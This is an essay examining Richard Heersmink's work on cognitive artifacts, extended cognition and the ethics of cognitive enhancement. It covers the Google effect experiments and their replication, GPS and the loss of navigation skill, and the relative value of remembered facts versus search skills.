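# Richard Heersmink on the internet, cognitive enhancement and the values of cognition

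## How can a tool outside the head enhance thinking, and why is that a moral matter?

Richard Heersmink is a philosopher of cognitive science and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In a series of papers beginning in 2015, he asks whether search engines, online maps and similar tools make people better or worse thinkers, and how to judge the change.

Many of the objects Heersmink writes about are much older than the internet. A *cognitive artifact* is a physical or digital object people use to help them think, such as a map, a diary, a calculator or a search engine. Someone who writes an appointment in a diary is *cognitive offloading*, which means handing part of a mental task, here remembering, to something outside the head. People have done this at least since they began writing on clay tablets. *Cognitive enhancement* is an improvement in how fast, accurately or widely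 someone can perform mental tasks. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *The Power of Representation*, called the power of the unaided mind "highly overrated" and said that people get their real powers by inventing aids.

Tools outside the head help largely because they differ from the brain. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, notes that memories in the brain blend with one another and change as new information comes in, while an entry in a notebook stays as the writer left it. Marks on paper also let people do things they can hardly do in their heads, such as multiply 3,567 by 5,674.

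A tool can make thinking faster. In the video game Tetris, players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, cite a calculation by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind but about 300 on the screen, including about 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it will fit, and not only to put it in place, so turning it on the screen replaces some of the thinking they would otherwise do in their heads.

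### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued from cases like this that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

In their best-known example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, because the information was available in her *biological memory*, the store in her brain. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the information was available in his notebook. They add a "Twin Otto", who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but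 once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and only the different address in his notebook explains why.

One objection is that someone could steal the notebook, or that Otto cannot read it in the shower. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga also loses access to her memory when she sleeps or drinks too much, and that the information only needs to be available in most situations where it is useful. They list four features of Otto's case: he rarely acts without the notebook where it is relevant, he can consult it without difficulty, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he wrote the entries because he accepted them at the time. They were unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They thought the internet of 1998 would lack several of these features for most users.

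This is the theory of *extended cognition*, which holds that some tools are part of the thinking itself. Its rival is *embedded cognition*, which the philosopher Robert Rupert defends. On that view, tools support thinking, sometimes heavily, but are never part of it, and Otto just uses a notebook to find out where the museum is. Both theories predict that Otto will walk to 53rd Street. In *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023) agree with several earlier philosophers that no evidence can currently decide between the two theories.

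### How closely a person and a tool fit together

Heersmink replaced the yes-or-no question in this dispute with eight scales, which he calls *dimensions of integration*. Each is a way in which a person and a tool can be more or less tightly joined.

| Dimension | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Whether information goes one way, both ways, or back and forth in steps that build on each other | A road sign; a shopping list; the draft of an essay |
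| Reliability | How dependably the user can get at the information | A paper diary needs no battery; an online diary survives the loss of the phone |
| Durability | How long and how often the user relies on the tool | A shopping list serves once, Otto's notebook for years |
| Trust | How readily the user takes the information as true | People seldom check their own diary entries |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention the handling takes | Otto's practised look-up; a beginner's first try at an abacus |
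| Informational transparency | How easily the user understands the content | A photograph; a brain scan |
| Individualisation | How far the tool suits one particular user | A personalised phone map; a traffic sign |
| Transformation | How far use of the tool changes the user's own abilities | A child learns to think in written numbers |

Each dimension describes the relation between a user and a tool, so the same map can rank high for one reader and low for another. This relation can also weaken without the user noticing. Heersmink recalls an Australian television commercial in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at home adds items to it. A list that other people can edit deserves less trust than one the shopper wrote by hand.

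Dense integration between a person and a tool generally counts as extended cognition and shallow integration as embedded cognition, with a grey area between them. Heersmink doesn't present his scales of integration as necessary and sufficient conditions or order them by importance, so although they are good for describing a case, they are poor for ranking two. For example, an essay draft involves an intense exchange of information for a few weeks, while Otto's notebook involves a simpler exchange for years. The framework doesn't determine which is more closely integrated with its user, and this becomes awkward once moral claims depend on the answer.

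### The pilot's checklist

"Enhancement" is ambiguous even when everyone agrees that a tool helps. Norman distinguished two senses in 1991, and Heersmink (2015), in *Extended mind and cognitive enhancement*, takes them up with the example of airline pilots, who make fewer mistakes when they use a checklist than when they rely on memory. Norman's *system view* considers the pilot and list together, as a memory system that is more reliable than the pilot alone. His *personal view* considers the task the pilot faces. The list replaces recalling the items with reading them, which is a different task, and does not improve the pilot's own memory, so in this sense it doesn't enhance anything.

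An examiner could therefore count the steps the pilot misses with the list in hand, or take the list away and count the steps the pilot can recall. Having used the list improves the pilot's result on the first test but not on the second, where the result is worse if years of reading have left the pilot out of practice. Both results are correct, so the same pilot can be "enhanced" and "diminished" at the same time. People who argue about whether technology makes us clever or stupid are often using different tests, with critics judging the person without the device and defenders judging the person with it. Which test matters more depends on how often the person will have to manage alone and what happens if they fail.

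Choosing between the tests does not require a theory of where the mind ends. Someone who thinks the pilot's mind stops at the skull can still count the errors the pilot makes when using the checklist. Cassinadri and Fasoli also use the checklist example, and they identify a skill that neither test measures. Pilots who reject the list and work from memory do more of the mental work themselves, but they run a higher risk of error. Those who use it show *metacognition*, in this case an understanding of their own limits and of the resources that make up for them. Metacognition is an ability of the person, and using a tool well can exercise it.

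### Drugs, diaries and the satnav

Ethicists who write about cognitive enhancement have focused mostly on drugs. Their standard case is a healthy student who takes Ritalin, a medicine for attention disorders, to concentrate in an exam. They worry about long-term safety, about employers who might press pilots or doctors to take such drugs, about whether a bought ability deserves admiration, and about people who cannot afford the drugs.

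Heersmink complains that the major handbooks of the field say little or nothing about artifacts. Yet artifacts are more widespread than drugs, have a stronger and more obvious effect, help with a broader range of tasks, and have done so for far longer. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg do mention external devices, but class them as "conventional" means of enhancement, which Heersmink takes to imply, more or less, that society has already accepted them. Familiar artifacts still raise moral questions. Examiners treat using a smartphone with internet access as cheating, and some people have much better access to information than others.

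Heersmink also argues against *technological instrumentalism*, the view that artifacts are neutral means and raise no moral questions of their own, because only the user's intentions make them good or bad. He gives three reasons and applies each to the satnav. First, artifacts can embody values. The sociologist Bruno Latour's example is the speed bump, which makes drivers slow down for safety; Heersmink's own satnav beeps when he drives too fast. Second, artifacts change experience, as the philosopher Don Ihde argued. A satnav alters the driver's sense of the surroundings by showing petrol stations and car parks that are not yet in view. Third, artifacts have unintended effects. Drivers who follow instructions may never learn the route, and some end up with a less detailed mental map of the area.

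These reasons are not equally strong. An instrumentalist can say that the value in the beep belongs to the engineers who put it there. Unintended effects are harder to deal with, because they can't be traced to the designer's or the driver's purposes. Heersmink grants that instrumentalism is compatible with such effects, but complains that it doesn't adequately account for them. The satnav does refute the popular slogan that everything depends on how you use a thing, since a driver can use the device exactly as intended, arrive on time, and still lose a skill. Heersmink would decide whether the gain is worth the loss by comparing the two.

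### Tools and personal identity

The rest of the 2015 paper is about the people who rely on tools. Clark and Chalmers had already described the information in Otto's notebook as a central part of his identity. Heersmink develops this idea through two questions philosophers ask about personal identity: what makes someone the same person over time, and what characterises a person at one moment.

On the first question, Heersmink draws on the theory that a person's identity over time consists in the story they can tell about their past. Some of the material for that story lies outside the brain, in photographs, souvenirs and furniture. Some people with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease wear a SenseCam, a small camera that hangs round the neck and takes pictures automatically through the day. Heersmink holds that these patients' visual record is literally part of their life story, and so part of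 who they are. Heersmink and Carter (2017), in *The philosophy of memory technologies*, add an everyday case from interviews that Daniela Petrelli and colleagues held in people's homes. One woman had kept a mug for nearly 20 years because it reminded her of working in publishing in London and of buying her first house.

His answer to the second question is less convincing. He observes that most people could not do some of their daily planning, navigating and calculating without their phones, and concludes that these devices partly define their users. This shows that phones affect what people can do, but it is a further step to say that they affect who people are, and a calculator app seems unlikely to be part of anyone's identity. The case is better for the photographs and the SenseCam record, because their content is about the person's own life.

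### Does the notebook have moral status?

If some tools are part of a person's mind or identity, damaging them may also harm the person. Clark and Chalmers suggested in 1998 that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. The philosopher Johnny Søraker concluded that information can have moral status, provided that it is both part of someone's mind and irreplaceable.

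Heersmink's main example is the homes of people with Alzheimer's disease. Patients put up labelled photographs of relatives, label doors and objects, keep memory books, and leave important things like chequebooks in plain view. If such a patient is moved to another building, or a helpful visitor tidies everything into drawers, the patient remembers less well, although nothing has happened in the brain. Heersmink thinks this is wrong in itself, apart from any wrong to the patient's property. He argues more generally that an artifact has a higher moral status the more a person depends on it in daily life and the more densely it is integrated with their own abilities, though there is no clear threshold.

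Heersmink did not hold this view consistently. In a companion paper, *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (2016), he writes that artifacts have moral status in extended systems but not in embedded ones. That is a difference in kind, so whether a patient's door labels have moral status depends on how the dispute between the two theories of mind is settled. The 2015 version, which uses a sliding scale, is easier to defend, as the objections to both versions show.

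Neil Levy, a philosopher who had urged ethicists to take the extended mind seriously, objects that the ethics of a tool depends on its effect on what the person can do, not on whether it is part of the mind or merely supports it. Heersmink says he agrees, but replies that the effects are typically stronger when a person depends more on a tool and is more densely integrated with it, so the distinction matters after all.

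This reply concedes most of Levy's point. If integration matters because it usually goes with large effects, then the effects are what matter morally and integration is only a sign of them. Even when integration and effects don't match, the seriousness of the wrong depends on the harm to the person. A traveller with no other source of information may depend completely on a printed timetable at a station, although it is not personalised and supplies information in only one direction. If Otto keeps an exact copy of his notebook at home, a thief who takes the original does him much less harm, although his integration with it is as dense as ever.

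The theory of extended cognition might still affect what kind of wrong it is to steal or tamper with a tool someone thinks with. Heersmink and Carter report the view of Carter and the philosopher Orestis Palermos that doing this to part of someone's extended mind should count as a personal assault. The embedded view supports a charge of theft with very serious consequences, although a court could punish the two offences equally severely.

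Cassinadri and Fasoli criticise related arguments that use moral reasons to support a theory of mind. Caroline King and Karina Vold discuss Dana, a student with a learning disability who plans and makes decisions with the help of a chart called a graphic organiser. They argue that if the chart is not part of Dana's mind, then Dana herself does less than her classmates, and that describing her this way marginalises her. They conclude that there is a moral reason to accept the theory of extended cognition, which counts the chart as part of her mind and so avoids this result. Cassinadri and Fasoli reply that this argument rests on a hidden premise that a person who depends on a tool is in a less worthy condition than one who does not. Without that premise, the embedded view does Dana no injustice, since it treats her as a skilled user of a chart that lies outside her mind. They compare her with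 Ava, who has the same disability and hands all her planning to ChatGPT. Calling both students "extended" would conceal how much more of the work Dana does herself.

They do not target Heersmink, who argues in the opposite direction, from facts about tool use to duties, but two of their points still affect his argument. If no evidence can decide between the embedded and extended views, his 2016 rule makes the moral status of many artifacts impossible to determine, whereas carers can observe how a patient copes with and without her labels. Ava's case also shows that strong dependence on a tool does not make the arrangement a good one. Cutting off her access to the software overnight would be cruel, but that does not mean she is better off with it than she would be with a chart.

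Philosophers usually say that a being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. A notebook does not matter for its own sake, and Heersmink explains the phrase in terms of people, saying that others ought not to interfere with their "distributed minds". In the 2016 paper he insists that an artifact is not cognitive in itself, that Otto's notebook has no beliefs, and that only sentient beings can be punished or rewarded.

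In that paper, Heersmink also holds that an artifact has cognitive status only while someone is using it, and that its moral status depends on its cognitive status. This is a problem if the notebook is supposed to have moral status of its own. A thief who took it while Otto slept would be taking an object without moral status, yet Otto would be as badly off as if the thief had taken it while he was using it. Clark and Chalmers avoid the problem because they hold that Otto's beliefs persist while the notebook is shut. A simpler solution, compatible with both theories of mind, is to say that the duty is owed to Otto, and that "the moral status of the notebook" is shorthand for how badly one would treat him by taking it.

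The same reading makes sense of the strangest consequence that Heersmink draws. If using artifacts weakens people's own abilities, people come to depend on the artifacts more, and the moral status of the artifacts rises. This is sensible as a claim about the owners of the artifacts. A driver who can no longer find the way home without a satnav has more to lose when the device fails or its maker withdraws it, so other people have more reason to take care. As a claim about the devices themselves it would be perverse, because a satnav would then deserve more protection the more it damaged its owner's sense of direction. Experiments would have to show how far ordinary tools do weaken their users.

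## Does relying on online tools weaken memory and other skills?

The fear that a tool may weaken its user goes back at least to Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful because those who trust written marks will stop practising their memory. In *The Internet, Cognitive Enhancement, and the Values of Cognition*, Heersmink (2016) compares this passage with the work of two recent critics of the internet, the writer Nicholas Carr (*The Shallows*) and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield (*Mind Change*).

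Carr argues that the brain, unlike a computer, which keeps a file as the user saved it, goes on processing a memory long after it arrives. It links the memory to other things the person knows, so that separate facts grow into a connected body of knowledge. He therefore accepts the web as a supplement to memory but objects to using it as a substitute. Greenfield compares facts to dots, and argues that people who remember only where to find the answers cannot join the dots into a view of the world because they have not learned them.

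This is the critics' strongest point, because the usual reply, that anyone can look up a fact in seconds, does not answer it. A reader who does not know when a famine and a revolution took place has no reason to wonder whether one led to the other, even if a search engine could quickly supply both dates. Heersmink had treated the same difference between brains and external records as an advantage of notebooks.

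Socrates expects the ability to memorise to decline for lack of practice, whereas Carr and Greenfield expect people to hold fewer facts in biological memory. That could happen even if everyone could still memorise as well as before.

### The experiments behind the Google effect

Heersmink traces part of the critics' case to a 2011 paper in *Science* by the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. The paper reported what is now called the *Google effect*, a tendency to remember information less well when one expects to be able to look it up. The effect concerns *semantic memory*, which is memory for facts rather than for personal experiences or how to do things. The team ran four experiments with undergraduates at Harvard and Columbia, according to The Week's *Has Google made us lose our minds?*

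In the first experiment, students answered trivia questions and then took a Stroop test, in which people name the colour of printed words and tend to be slower when a word's meaning is already on their mind. After hard questions, the students were slower to name the colour of computer-related words than of general ones. The researchers concluded that people who don't know an answer start thinking of computers, but the experiment did not test memory.

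The teaching page *Sparrow (2011)* gives the designs and results of the other two experiments, which did test memory. In one, 60 Harvard students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, including one that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save their entries and that they could consult them later, and half believed it would erase each entry. The researchers also told half the students to try to remember the statements. Everyone then had ten minutes to write down as many as they could.

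| What the students expected | Recall when told to remember | Recall when not told to |
|---|---|---|
| The computer will save the statements | 19% | 22% |
| The computer will erase the statements | 29% | 31% |

The instruction to remember made no significant difference, but the belief about saving did.

In the other, 34 Columbia students typed 30 statements, and after each one the computer showed which of six folders it was saved in. The students later remembered the folder but not the statement in 30% of cases, the statement but not the folder in 11%, both in 17% and neither in 38%. Sparrow and her colleagues inferred that people remember where to find information better than the information itself. The comparison was not quite fair, because students had to recall the statements on a blank sheet, but for the folders they got part of the statement as a reminder and had only six possible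 answers.

Heersmink describes the whole study as a test of 46 Harvard undergraduates, but the Wilson Quarterly's *The Internet hasn't so much diminished our memory as tweaked it* (2011) gives that number for the Stroop experiment alone. The original researchers later told a team repeating that experiment that the 46 in their paper was an error and that 69 students had taken part.

### Heersmink's replies

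Heersmink thinks the internet very likely changes memory, but he denies that these experiments show it. His first reason is that no student in them used Google or the web. They typed trivia into a laboratory computer, whereas people go online for maps, recipes and train times. The British Psychological Society made a similar comment when the results were new, and added that students might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends. If so, the effect is not specific to Google. But if people make less effort to remember information whenever they trust that it is stored elsewhere, they probably do the same with the web.

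He also objects that the sample was narrow. The world had about 3.5 billion internet users in 2016, nearly half of them in Asia, and Harvard students are an elite even within the rich Western societies that psychologists study most. Correcting his figure of 46 doesn't weaken this objection much, since the other students also attended elite American universities.

A third reply is that people may take more care to remember information with real consequences. Someone who misremembers a train time misses the train, but forgetting about the ostrich has no such consequence. Heersmink presents this as plausible but cites no experiment to support it.

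He suggests that people can also learn information by looking it up. Sparrow and Ljubica Chatman argued in 2013 that repeated exposure to online information may still fix it in memory, and Heersmink compares this with open-book exams, which help students retain what they look up. For example, a commuter who checks the same departure time often enough will probably learn it.

Heersmink's last reply is to Carr's remark that long-term memory is almost unlimited, so using the web frees up no space. He says people go online not to free up space but because human memory is unreliable, especially about details, and an external record is more stable.

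Most of these replies do not address Carr's main point. The objections about trivia and students weaken the evidence that people store fewer facts, but leave open what would follow if people did store fewer. The reply about unreliable memory explains why people use external records, but not how those records affect them. It also defends the web as a supplement, which Carr already accepts.

Only the replies about consequences and repeated look-ups bear on his argument, because facts that do enter the brain can form connections there. Both replies depend on how people behave. A student in an open-book exam has to use the information to answer a question, unlike someone who glances at a search result and closes the page.

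### How the verdict has aged

Heersmink concluded in 2016 that the available evidence did not support strong claims about harm to memory. In 2018, the Social Sciences Replication Project repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including the Stroop experiment. It confirmed 13 of the original findings, but not the Stroop result (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*). The original effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.368. In the repeat, with 234 people, it was 0.050, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.449).

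Sparrow and her co-authors sent the team no materials, so the team rebuilt the experiment from the published description and later learned that its version differed from the original in several ways. For instance, the original students had to remember a new six-digit number for each word, while those in the repeat kept the same number throughout. Camerer and colleagues think it implausible that this explains the failure but can't rule it out. The error over the sample size also left them with about an 81% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original, instead of the planned 90%. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) reports the result of a further attempt.

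These failures support Heersmink's caution, but people often overstate what they show. They cast doubt on the claim that hard questions make people think of computers, without settling whether people forget information they expect a computer to save.

The evidence on that question has grown stronger. In a short review, *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) report considerable evidence that people who can offload information while learning it are less likely to recall it later, at least partly because they make less effort to learn it. In *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that the effect is more likely when people browse on a phone than on a computer, stronger in people who have used the internet before, and weaker in those who already know more.

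These results support Heersmink's prediction that the effects would vary with the user and the technology. They also make it harder to call the effect itself unproven. The finding about prior knowledge gives Carr some support too, since it suggests that having more knowledge already in memory protects against the effect. If so, the Harvard students may have been less affected than most people, and the narrow sample that Heersmink complained about could have made the effect look too small.

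One experiment comes close to testing Carr's claim about connections. Cash and colleagues describe a study in which Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun asked people to learn about a topic using either Google or an AI system, and then to write advice for a friend without any help. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter, less distinctive and, according to raters, less helpful. Melumad and Yun argue that this is because people who search have to open links and combine what they find, while the AI system combines it for them. This supports Carr's view that people need to connect facts for themselves, but it also shows that they can make some of these connections while using the web. The experiment had no group that worked from memory alone, so it can't show whether searching is itself worse than relying on memory.

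Searching online may also make it harder for people to notice that they remember less. Heersmink mentions in passing a 2015 study by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, who found that people who search the internet overestimate their own knowledge because they mistake information that is online for information they know. This weakens the hope that users will notice the gaps in their memory and fill the important ones. The illusion may be weaker with AI, since the AI users in Melumad and Yun's study felt less ownership of what they had learned than the Google users did.

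### What GPS does to its users

Heersmink concedes that navigation tools can do much more harm. He and the philosopher Alexander Gillett argue that satnavs and phone maps can undermine five "epistemic virtues", or capacities that help people gain knowledge: memory, perception, attention, intellectual autonomy and intellectual carefulness. Memory and perception are largely innate. The other three are closer to *intellectual virtues* in the usual sense, which are learned character traits, such as curiosity or carefulness, that help people reach the truth and avoid error.

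Gillett and Heersmink (2019), in *How navigation systems transform epistemic virtues*, attribute the harm to the device doing work that its users would otherwise do themselves. Someone with a paper map has to match it to the streets and to their own mental picture of the area, and many people turn the map until it lines up with what they see. A GPS device does this matching for its users. They learn the route as a list of turns, but not where the places along it are in relation to one another, which they would need to know to find another way.

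Several experiments fit this explanation. In a German zoo, visitors who followed spoken and visual directions, as GPS users do, remembered the layout less well than visitors with a paper map. In Japan, people who walked through an unfamiliar area with GPS drew poorer sketch maps afterwards than people who had used a paper map or had first walked the route with a guide. The GPS users also walked further and found the task harder. A study of 12 people in a driving simulator had a similar result. In London, Negin Minaei found that the heaviest users of GPS drew the least complete maps of the city.

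These results count against Heersmink's earlier suggestion that people remember information that has real consequences. A mistake with directions gets a traveller lost, yet people who could rely on a device still learned less about where they were.

However, the zoo, Japanese walking and simulator studies only show that GPS users learned less about a place on one trip. They could have a good sense of direction that they didn't use. The London study concerns long-term habits, but it cannot show whether relying on GPS makes people worse at finding their way or whether people who are already bad at it rely on GPS more.

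Gillett and Heersmink's evidence on perception and attention comes from observations of American drivers, who paid less attention to landmarks when they followed a navigation device, and from a collection of accidents. One woman in Belgium followed her satnav to Croatia. Other drivers died after following theirs into deserts or the sea. These stories show that drivers can make this mistake but not how often they do, and people with paper maps get lost too.

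Their richest case is the Inuit of Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, whom Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs studied. Compasses don't work so close to the magnetic pole, and the ice and snow keep shifting, so hunters learned to steer by the wind, snowdrifts, stars and animals. They could name 16 bearings in relation to four prevailing winds. Young people learned this on long dog-sled journeys, when experienced travellers had time to quiz them. GPS came into wide use there in less than ten years, and elders fear that the young no longer learn enough to travel safely.

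A rescue party once set out in a blizzard behind a man with a GPS device, which led them in a straight line towards terrain that could have killed them. An elder who knew the area kept them out of it. This is what Gillett and Heersmink mean by a loss of carefulness and autonomy: someone who knows only the device can't judge its directions or manage when they are wrong. They don't think autonomy means doing without help, and they grant that GPS has benefits in Igloolik, where even sceptical elders agree that it saves fuel when hunters have to cross moving ice in fog.

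One of the two remedies Gillett and Heersmink propose is to redesign the device. In a pilot study with 58 people, Klaus Gramann and colleagues added details about landmarks to the usual directions, such as what food a corner restaurant serves. When participants later navigated the same virtual city without the device, those who had heard the extra details made fewer errors. They also placed more landmarks correctly on a sketch map, 5.88 on average against 3.71, and did not report a heavier workload. The test came soon after the training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

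The other remedy is *cognitive diligence*, the philosopher Richard Menary's term for a balance between checking everything and checking nothing. A driver might rely on the device in an unfamiliar city but try to learn the roads near home. But checking a device takes some knowledge of the area and some navigational skill, as Gillett and Heersmink acknowledge, and the people who rely on GPS most may have the least of either. The redesigned device requires less of them because it builds up the knowledge they would need for checking.

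Gillett has since co-written a more relaxed account, *Being where?* (Mingon, Gillett and Sutton 2026). They argue that people's spatial memory was fragmentary long before GPS and always depended on local customs, other people and the features of the place. They therefore think it is wrong to compare GPS users with an imaginary traveller who has a complete mental map. They accept that constant use can have bad effects, but deny that these are inevitable. Some users become passive, while others work the device into skills they already have.

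The two papers agree more than their tones suggest, since both recommend better design and neither recommends giving up GPS. They disagree about how much the device itself is to blame. The experiments compare the average GPS user with the average user of other aids, so they cannot rule out that a skilled minority loses nothing. But the average matters for policy, because most people use a device in whatever way its design makes easiest.

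### Skills and basic abilities

In their review, Cash and colleagues distinguish *skills*, which people learn by practice, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from *basic cognitive abilities*, such as selective attention and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). Offloading the practice should stop people from acquiring skills and let existing ones decay.

They cite a study of high-school students learning new mathematics. Students with an AI tool that would solve the practice problems for them did better on those problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test taken without AI. A third group used an AI tutor that probed their understanding without giving them the answers, and they did no worse on the test than the students who had never had AI.

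Trained professionals may lose skills too. Before an AI detection tool was introduced, doctors examining the bowel found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in about 28.4% of patients. In the three months after its introduction, they found them in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. This comparison of two periods was not a controlled experiment, so other changes could have contributed, and Cash and colleagues say only that the tool may have led to a loss of skill. But the decline is large for such a short time, and a missed adenoma can be fatal.

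They are less worried about basic abilities. Decades of research on "brain training" show that people who practise a mental task get better at that task but hardly at anything else. If practice does so little to improve the underlying abilities, going without it may do them little harm. This would count against the broadest form of Socrates's prediction, that people who rely on writing will lose the power to remember. It answers Carr less well, because someone with intact abilities may still have learned too few facts to connect.

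The inference from training is also weaker than it looks, because an ability that is hard to raise above its normal level might still fall below it after long disuse. Schooling does seem to raise basic abilities modestly, so they are not completely fixed. Cash and colleagues leave open whether decades of offloading to AI, or offloading in early childhood, could also change them.

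## Which mental skills are worth most once the internet exists?

Even if people lose some knowledge and skills because of the internet, they may gain enough in return to be better off. In the last part of his 2016 paper, Heersmink compares two situations that roughly correspond to life with the internet and life before it. People either remember fewer facts but have vastly more information available outside their heads, or remember more facts but have much less information available. Heersmink puts these situations at opposite ends of a spectrum, and people move towards the internet end the more they use the web as an external memory.

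Heersmink treats the change in mental skills as a trade-off, which is acceptable if people gain more than they lose. The writer Clive Thompson had argued that people have been losing old mental skills and gaining new ones ever since Socrates, and have benefited overall. Heersmink largely agrees, and his main example is writing. Literate societies partly gave up their culture of spoken storytelling, but much of their progress in philosophy, science, engineering, law and literature would have been impossible without written language. He thinks the same is true of maps, number systems, calculators and clocks.

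This reasoning is *consequentialist*, meaning that the value of a change depends on its results. Heersmink recognises that some people will reject it because they think a skill like remembering is worth cultivating for its own sake, whatever they might gain by giving it up. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of value.

### Two kinds of value

*Intrinsic value* is the worth a skill has apart from its uses. Heersmink argues that reading, calculating, navigating and remembering all have it, because they give life meaning and are part of how people see themselves. He points out that people who lose such skills through a stroke or an accident often feel they have changed for the worse as persons. This is weak evidence, since a stroke also takes away independence, which people need for practical reasons. He also quotes a more convincing remark by the ethicist Allen Buchanan that most people enjoy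 knowledge for its own sake.

A skill's *instrumental value* comes from what it lets someone achieve in a given society. It varies with the person's work and the available technology. A writer needs to read more than to calculate, while an accountant may need the opposite. In a society without writing, people who can remember and retell long stories are essential because that is how information spreads. Writing reduced the demand for this skill, and Heersmink thinks the internet has likewise reduced the demand for memorizing facts, though the intrinsic value of both skills presumably hasn't changed.

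Heersmink holds that people can compare intrinsic value within one skill, so that a rich memory has more intrinsic value than a poor one. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's survey of the literature on intrinsic value, he says that comparisons between skills, such as reading and calculating, are very difficult and perhaps impossible. In a footnote, he allows that individuals may be able to rank skills for themselves, as when one person finds more value in solving Sudoku puzzles than another does.

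### Adding up gains and losses

Heersmink applies both kinds of value to three abilities.

| Ability | Where it has more intrinsic value | Where it has more instrumental value | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts | Before the internet | Before the internet | People have more knowledge in biological memory |
| Solving problems | With the internet | With the internet | People can find their way with Google Maps or look up an answer on Wikipedia |
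| Being informed | With the internet | With the internet | People can keep up to date and find what they need to know |

(In his paragraph on intrinsic value, Heersmink accidentally swaps the numbers he gave the two situations. The table follows his reasons.)

In each row, both kinds of value favour the same situation, but they differ in whether we can combine the rows into an overall judgement. If intrinsic values are not comparable between skills, we cannot say whether better problem-solving makes up for a poorer memory. Heersmink concludes that intrinsic value may not help much with an overall judgement.

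Heersmink admits that instrumental value is also hard to quantify, but thinks the internet has clearly brought large gains. Online courses have opened higher education to huge numbers of people, Google Maps has made it easy to get around unfamiliar places, WikiLeaks has given journalists documents they could hardly have obtained otherwise, and online journals have sped up scientific debate. If all this leaves us with fewer facts in biological memory, he writes, "we indeed gain more than we lose". He concludes that in an information society, skill in navigating, evaluating, comparing and synthesising online information is usually worth more than a large store of remembered facts.

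### Problems with the comparison

Few people have to choose between Heersmink's two situations. A school can't abolish the internet, but it can decide how much its pupils should memorise now that they have it. Heersmink's spectrum leaves out Carr's preferred option, a well-stocked memory with the web as a supplement, because on it more of one always means less of the other. Google Maps and online journals would be just as useful to people who remembered more, so their benefits are no argument for remembering less. Likewise, the analogy with writing shows that societies gained by adopting writing, but not that they gained by letting their memory for stories decline.

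Heersmink's conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about how pupils should spend their time. Pupils who spend an hour memorising dates can't spend that hour learning to check a source. This trade-off is real, but it is much smaller than the one between having the internet and not having it.

The table also mixes the two tests from the example of the pilot's checklist. Heersmink counts only what is in the person's head for remembering, but he counts what the person can do with Google Maps for solving problems. If he counted person and tool together in every row, the internet would improve remembering too. If he counted only the person, it might make navigation worse, as his later work with Gillett suggests.

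A driver who follows spoken directions from Google Maps reaches the right address with little experience of finding the way. This hardly matters for the instrumental value of navigating, since travellers mostly care about arriving. It matters more for intrinsic value, which Heersmink bases partly on the experience of using a skill, so Google Maps probably does not add to the intrinsic value of navigating.

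Another difficulty is that values can matter even when nobody can compare them. Someone who can't rank friendship against professional success still has a reason to hesitate before giving up a friend for a promotion. Heersmink's verdict therefore covers only instrumental value, and he doesn't really answer people who value remembering for its own sake. His footnote about Sudoku suggests a partial answer. If the intrinsic value of skills differs from person to person, a society could base schooling on instrumental value and let individuals pursue other skills they love. But people seldom come to love a skill that nobody taught them, so schools can't be neutral about which skills people come to love.

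Heersmink also writes that value judgements about the internet's effects on thinking should wait for better evidence, yet he makes one himself. His best defence is that his judgement is conditional. He says that *if* people are exchanging some remembered facts for all this progress, they gain. This already allows for the loss that critics fear, so the stronger evidence that has since appeared for the Google effect does not refute it. However, it assumes that people lose only facts, and the loss is greater if Carr is right that they also lose the connections between them.

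Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) suspect much greater harm. In *The Memory Paradox*, they suggest that schools' move away from memorisation, together with reliance on devices, has contributed to falling IQ scores in several rich countries. They acknowledge that the timing does not prove causation. It is especially weak evidence that the internet caused the decline, which began with people born in the mid-1970s, who had mostly left school before Google existed.

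### Knowing enough to search

Oakley and colleagues have a better argument, which challenges the idea that search skills can replace stored knowledge. They imagine a nurse who works out a dose on a calculator and enters a wrong number. If she knows her multiplication tables, an answer ten times too large will surprise her. Otherwise, she has no expectation to compare it with and may give the patient the wrong dose.

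They make the same point about online information, drawing on the education writer E. D. Hirsch. People who know nothing about a subject can't tell whether a claim about it is plausible, or know what to search for. In a 1987 study by George Miller and Patricia Gildea, children looked up unfamiliar words and then wrote nonsensical sentences with them because they misunderstood the definitions.

The nurse is imaginary and the study is about vocabulary, so neither shows how much knowledge an adult needs to use the web well. Together, though, they make it plausible that evaluating information, one of the skills Heersmink prizes most, consists partly of already knowing things. If so, neither knowledge nor skill in search is worth more in general, because the value of training in search depends on what the learner already knows.

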